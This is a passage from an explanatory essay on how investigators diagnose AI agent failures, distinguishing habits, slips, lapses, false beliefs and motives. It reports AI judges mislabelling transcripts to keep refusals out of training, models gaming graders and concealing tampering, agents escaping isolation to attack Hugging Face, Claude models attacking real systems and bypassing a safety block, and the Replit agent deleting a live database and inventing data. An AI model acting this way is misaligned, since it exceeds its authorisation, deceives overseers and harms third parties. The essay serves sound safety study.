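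A judge that had misread the transcripts, or that habitually approved of ethical refusals, would have made the same errors regardless of how the labels would be used. These judges changed their labels when the described consequences changed, as one would expect if they wanted to protect the refusals from training. Unclear wording explains some of the errors, because Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of calls when the prompt described no consequence, and the judges often reasoned in such cases that refusing a bad order was a kind of compliance. But when the researchers added a third label for declining to answer, which a judge with ethical objections could have used, Claude models still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls.

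Models from other companies made far fewer errors under the original wording. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models care about, so this doesn't show that the other models are more reliable judges.

### What the two-way division leaves out

Whether an incident was misalignment or a mistake is a reasonable first question, but the "mistake" category groups very different failures. By the forensics team's definitions, an agent made a mistake if it mistook the backup for leftover files, typed the wrong name, or deleted the directory out of habit. Better information would help only the first agent. Calling the deletion a mistake can also suggest that there is no motive left to find, but the agent that mistook the backup for leftover files wanted to finish the build, and it may have wanted this enough to skip an inspection.

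A slip can even look like misalignment. The agent that typed the wrong name knew which directory was the backup and that the developer wanted to keep it. If she asks it in the third person whether to delete the backup, it will say no, just as Kimi said that the type errors needed fixing. She might then conclude that it deleted the backup knowingly. To avoid this mistake, she has to find out whether the agent knew what its command would delete, not just whether it knew the backup was valuable.

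States like desperation cause the opposite problem. A desperate model may write that it is cheating and carry on. By the team's definition it is then misaligned, even if it would never cheat without the pressure. Investigators need a test for each of these failures beyond those that separate a motive from a false belief.

| Failure | Likely verdict | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Mistake | Make the action useless, as in the devaluation test, and see whether the agent still does it |
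| Slip | Mistake, or misalignment if the investigator tests only general knowledge | Restart the agent after its decision and compare its commands with the decision |
| Lapse | Mistake, or misalignment if the instruction is still in the record | Repeat the instruction just before the action |
| Emotion-like state | Misalignment | Keep the facts and options the same, and remove the pressure or subtract the emotion vector |

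These classes matter in practice if they cover much of what current models do wrong. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively attributes current models' misbehaviour to "subconscious" drives and heuristics, combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation, rather than to coherent goals or intentional sabotage. The post still counts this as serious misalignment, so on that view an investigator who finds no plan to cause harm has not shown that the model is safe.

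Direct evidence also comes from models that know the relevant facts and choose against them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes scenes in which a model must put either a living creature or an object first, such as a dog at little risk and a phone that the delay will probably damage. The researchers asked about each risk separately before asking for the decision. With thinking switched on, Qwen3.5-27B correctly said in every conversation that the creature faced less risk, but still put it first in 57.81% of them. A false belief about the risks can't explain those choices. The model may value animals more than phones, or it may have a habit of protecting living things regardless of the size of the risk. Kimi K3 made such choices in 26.23% of the conversations where it had judged the risks correctly, but in only 3.85% when it used more thinking effort. This suggests that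 Kimi had often failed to use what it knew, as people do when they make a slip.

It can be hard to tell whether an investigator has found a motive or a habit. Singh and Kroiz gave DeepSeek R1 a maths test with a note that appeared to come from an earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy said it had made the questions easier in order to prevent the use of AI in weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the note in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee. Singh and Kroiz conclude that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. R1 might instead have been continuing a pattern in its record without wanting to be consistent. But simple imitation can't fully explain the result, because R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier copy had done it for fun.

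*Why do models task game* addresses the same question about "task gaming", in which a model pursues the appearance of success at the expense of what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success would earn points. A crude habit would not vary with all of these beliefs, so the model was probably acting at least partly for reasons.

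### Artificial tests and missing evidence

All of these methods depend on experiments that resemble the situations investigators care about. Kroiz and Singh built more than 20 test environments and found many ways such tests can go wrong. In one, a file contained instructions to leave certain files out of a report so that the model would avoid retraining. When the model complied, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was trying to avoid retraining or just following the instructions. The number game has a different flaw. No competent examiner would leave the answer in the source code, so the model may have taken the leaked path for part of the puzzle.

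Searching for bad behaviour can also mislead researchers about its causes. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour in their first simulations, so they adjusted them until some appeared. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they selected the version with the threat for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their simulations using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

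A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than usual. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which misbehaviour a scenario was testing for and then misbehaved on purpose. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show an effect. Kimi K2.5 also behaved almost identically in the funding email whether or not it mentioned a test. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

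The absence of a cover-up is weak evidence for similar reasons. Kimi K2 Thinking may have suspected a test, failed to understand what the choice of review meant, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. *Model Incrimination* therefore reports only limited confidence that Kimi didn't know it was going against the user's wishes.

When an agent passes a test for deliberate wrongdoing, the result is stronger evidence if an agent that knew it was doing wrong would usually fail. Suppose the developer gives the disk agent a chance to hide its deletions from her, and it hides none in ten runs. If an agent that knew it was doing wrong would hide them half the time, the chance of it hiding none in ten runs would be about 0.1%. If it would hide them only 2% of the time, perhaps because the option is confusing, that chance would be about 82%, and the developer has learned almost nothing. She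 can estimate the rate by giving the same choice to a model she has instructed to delete backups and conceal it. If that model rarely uses the option, she needs a better test.

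## Explaining failures in deployed agents

A developer who suspects a model of wrongdoing can build a test and run it hundreds of times. After a real incident, investigators may have only a single record, and sometimes only the company that made the agent can rerun it. People want an explanation right away, and the first one to circulate may be the agent's own.

### The agent that said it had panicked

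In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, had told it not to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote when questioned that it had run commands without permission and had panicked in response to "empty queries", presumably requests for data that returned nothing. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it himself.

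Other outlets repeated the explanation. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's admission, and SFist (2025) wrote in its headline that the agent "panics". Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data and reports to hide what it had done. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, states this motive as fact.

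Panic would be an emotion-like cause of the deletion. To call the invented records a cover-up is to give the agent a reason for them, that it wanted to hide the loss and believed the records would do so. The evidence for panic is the explanation the agent wrote afterward, when Lemkin questioned it, and that explanation is only a hypothesis. The agent may instead have had a habit of rebuilding any database that looked empty, which does little harm when the database contains only test data. Or the instruction to change nothing may have stopped influencing the agent by then, which would make the deletion a lapse.

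The cover-up explanation fits some of the facts badly. Telling a user that his data is gone for good makes the damage look worse, which is an odd way to hide it. The agent may not have known about the recovery feature, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described it. The invented records fit a cover-up better, but programmers also fill empty databases with made-up records for testing, and the agent could have been doing the same.

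Fortune's account mentions no rerun of the agent, but some useful reruns are easy to design. Replit could restore the database, let the queries return data and see whether the agent still deletes it. It could also wait until just before the deletion and repeat the instruction to change nothing. To test the claim about recovery, it could show the agent the relevant page of documentation and ask again. Testing for panic would require access to the model's activations.

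The choice of words matters because different words suggest different remedies. "Panicked" suggests that the agent knew better and would have behaved well under less pressure, so one remedy might be to reduce the pressure. "To cover up" suggests dishonesty that could reappear in any task. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve recovery and add a planning-only mode. Replit did not have to choose between the explanations, because separating the databases protects live data whether the agent panics, is dishonest or has a bad habit.

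### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation, cooperated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

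In each task, an agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a secret code as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because of unintended flaws. The agents soon found another way to work out the codes, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any code they had obtained improperly. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face. Their primary reason for doing this included a false belief, since METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check and the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the codes.

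METR based its account of the agents' motives on their chains of thought. It had AI models label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or attempts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and it thinks these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

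A less intentional explanation is that many agents joined because others were already doing it. More than 90% of the agents established on their shared message board joined the attack. They often took up whatever work was under way without much deliberation, and often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so messages from other agents may have cued them to take part.

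METR's method could easily miss this. The model that read most of the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. An analyst that takes the agent's viewpoint will tend to explain an action by reasons even when only a cue triggered it, much as people say they drink coffee because they are tired when they drink it out of habit.

An investigator could distinguish between these explanations by truthfully telling the agents that the scorer checks only the code. If they had attacked Hugging Face to get past the imagined check, they should now submit their codes and not attack the site. If they still joined whenever other agents were attacking, the other agents' behavior would matter more than beliefs about the scorer. But METR couldn't rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

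Without such a test, a belief-desire explanation can fit too easily. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post about the Hugging Face incident, observes that we can explain an agent's decision to continue by saying that it valued success more than staying within its authorisation. If it had stopped, we could have said that it understood the limits and respected them. In July, most agents that noticed they were exceeding their task continued anyway, but METR found one that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

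### What Anthropic's models believed

Anthropic has publicly changed its explanation of a similar set of incidents. Four Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during hacking exercises in 2026. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures and attributed them to a false belief that the systems were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

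Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. In the July account, the models had made a mistake, but in the September account, their aim of finishing the task also helped produce the belief, as when people believe what they want to be true. Davidson regarded such wishful thinking as a form of irrationality.

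To look for this bias, Anthropic took each tool result from the most serious incident and showed it on its own to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap is reasonable, since the model had read that it had no internet access and the copies saw each result without that context. But when researchers paused the record and asked about harm, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and 27% of replies they had described to it as private notes, a difference that evidence alone shouldn't produce.

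Anthropic also ran counterfactual tests. It restarted the models partway through the original records after changing something they had just read.

| Model | Change | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems are real | Acted much as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system is on the public internet | Never continued the attack by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
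| Mythos 5 | A reminder to stay within the task, just before the action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target is an established business | Acted against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Acted against it in 23% of reruns, mostly just reading |
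| Opus 4.7 | A firmer note from the user prohibiting access | Never acted against it |

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 support a false-belief explanation, though not the one Anthropic first proposed. The model knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Evidence that the company was real therefore didn't change the model's behavior, but evidence that it lacked permission did. The model may also have treated the notice as an order, so some of the notice's effect could be obedience. Anthropic still calls the model reckless because it hardly ever asked whether it had permission. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

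Mythos 5's beliefs are harder to identify. In one version of the test, the stronger signs led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but its actions barely changed. Its actions therefore can't have depended on its stated belief that everything was simulated. Perhaps it needed only some chance that the systems were simulated, which would explain why a plain statement that they were real stopped it when strong hints didn't.

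The effect of the reminders suggests a cause more like a habit. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder, and a reminder had much less effect once the model had taken a few more turns of its own. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also distorted how the model interpreted new evidence. The reminder may have become less effective because the model had resumed the attack, or just because the reminder was further back in the text. Researchers could test these two explanations by filling the intervening turns with unrelated work.

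The third model, an internal research model, stopped attacking one system when it recognised a real company's name. But when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Replacing the name with a fictitious one reduced this to zero, so the real name had some effect, but the model usually continued even after seeing it. An explanation based only on the original run would have overstated how reliably the name made the model stop.

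These tests are limited because a rerun begins with the model's own attack already in the record, which may encourage the model to continue. Anthropic says it still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising given what happened in July. Anthropic has also given METR access for an independent investigation.

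### Matching the remedy to the cause

If an agent acts on a false belief, correcting the belief should help. Opus 4.7 needed a clear statement of which systems it could touch. Telling OpenAI's agents how the scorer worked might have prevented their attack on Hugging Face, which their false belief explains. But they would then have cheated by submitting the codes, because the correction would not have changed their aim of getting a pass by any means.

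Changing an aim usually requires more training. Anthropic now trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Researchers gave additional training of this kind to a copy of a partly trained Mythos 5, and its median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.

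Training can also make the problem worse. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, in which none of the eight ordinary models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. Such training can therefore lead to an attack like the one in July, though the simulation doesn't establish that it did so at OpenAI.

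A simulated test can't easily show whether a model still concludes too readily that it is in a simulation. In a replica of the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. If the replica contained clear signs that it was simulated, their conclusion was justified. These runs don't show how often the newer models would make the same claim about a real system.

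The timing of a correction matters for a habit, or for anything like Anthropic's momentum effect. An instruction at the start of a thirty-hour task will probably do little. A harness could repeat the task's limits before each action that affects an outside system, which is when the reminder worked best in the reruns.

Sometimes an agent needs a way to give up. When Anthropic told its internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. Calling that model relentless would omit that it tried to abandon the task eight times before it attacked someone else's systems. A misconfigured command had prevented it from quitting.

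A developer can also add a check that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic tested one from its coding product on the incident records, and how the models behaved after a block fits the explanations above. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, as one would expect of an agent that had wrongly thought it had permission. Mythos 5 often tried to bypass the block. The check would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, partly because they looked like a normal exercise.

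Checks that rely on an agent's reasons can repeat the agent's errors. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as evidence that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, however, the monitor depended on the reasoning, because the reasoning was the only place where the model acknowledged the harm it had done.

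Limiting an agent's permissions is the remedy that depends least on how its failure is explained. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned, but someone configured them wrongly. A developer who relies on permissions alone is assuming that nobody will make that kind of error again.

### The conditions and the people who set them

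James Reason, the psychologist who classified slips and lapses, also argued that accident inquiries should look past the last person to act and examine the conditions that made the error likely. In these cases, an agent acted last, and the conditions included a live database that an experimental tool could access, tasks that nobody could complete and an exit command that didn't work.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes such failures to a gap between what people authorise and what they get. A user approves a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm comes from the whole sequence. Someone might approve forty-seven steps without seeing where they lead. This explanation fits the Replit incident less well, because Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes and the deletion was clearly wrong without tracing a long sequence of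 steps. Replit's software didn't enforce his instruction.

In another of Huang's examples, a researcher at Meta asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she told it to stop. According to Huang, its memory system had dropped the original instruction. "It ignored her" would then be a poor explanation of why the deletions began, because the instruction may no longer have been in the model's input. That phrase might still be a fair description of its response to her stop commands.

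Some critics think that describing systems in mental terms draws attention away from such conditions. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another in social settings, not a property inside a system. They cite a study in which some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not. They also warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then fall on the model instead of its developers.

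The Replit case shows how this can happen. A reader told that "the agent panicked" may blame the agent and never ask why it could reach live data. Masad did not use this excuse, and said that the deletion "should never be possible". Similarly, METR's report describes in detail what OpenAI's agents wanted, but its agreed scope did not include how training had produced those wants. METR thinks a full inquiry should cover this. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

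Anthropic's assessment is evidence that the two kinds of explanation can be used together. It calls the models reckless and biased, which are mental terms, and also describes a training decision that probably contributed to their behavior. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on early forms of the impossible tasks and another without them. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Describing the model's reasoning might help an investigator know to look for that decision, but an investigator who stopped at "the model was reckless" would not find it.
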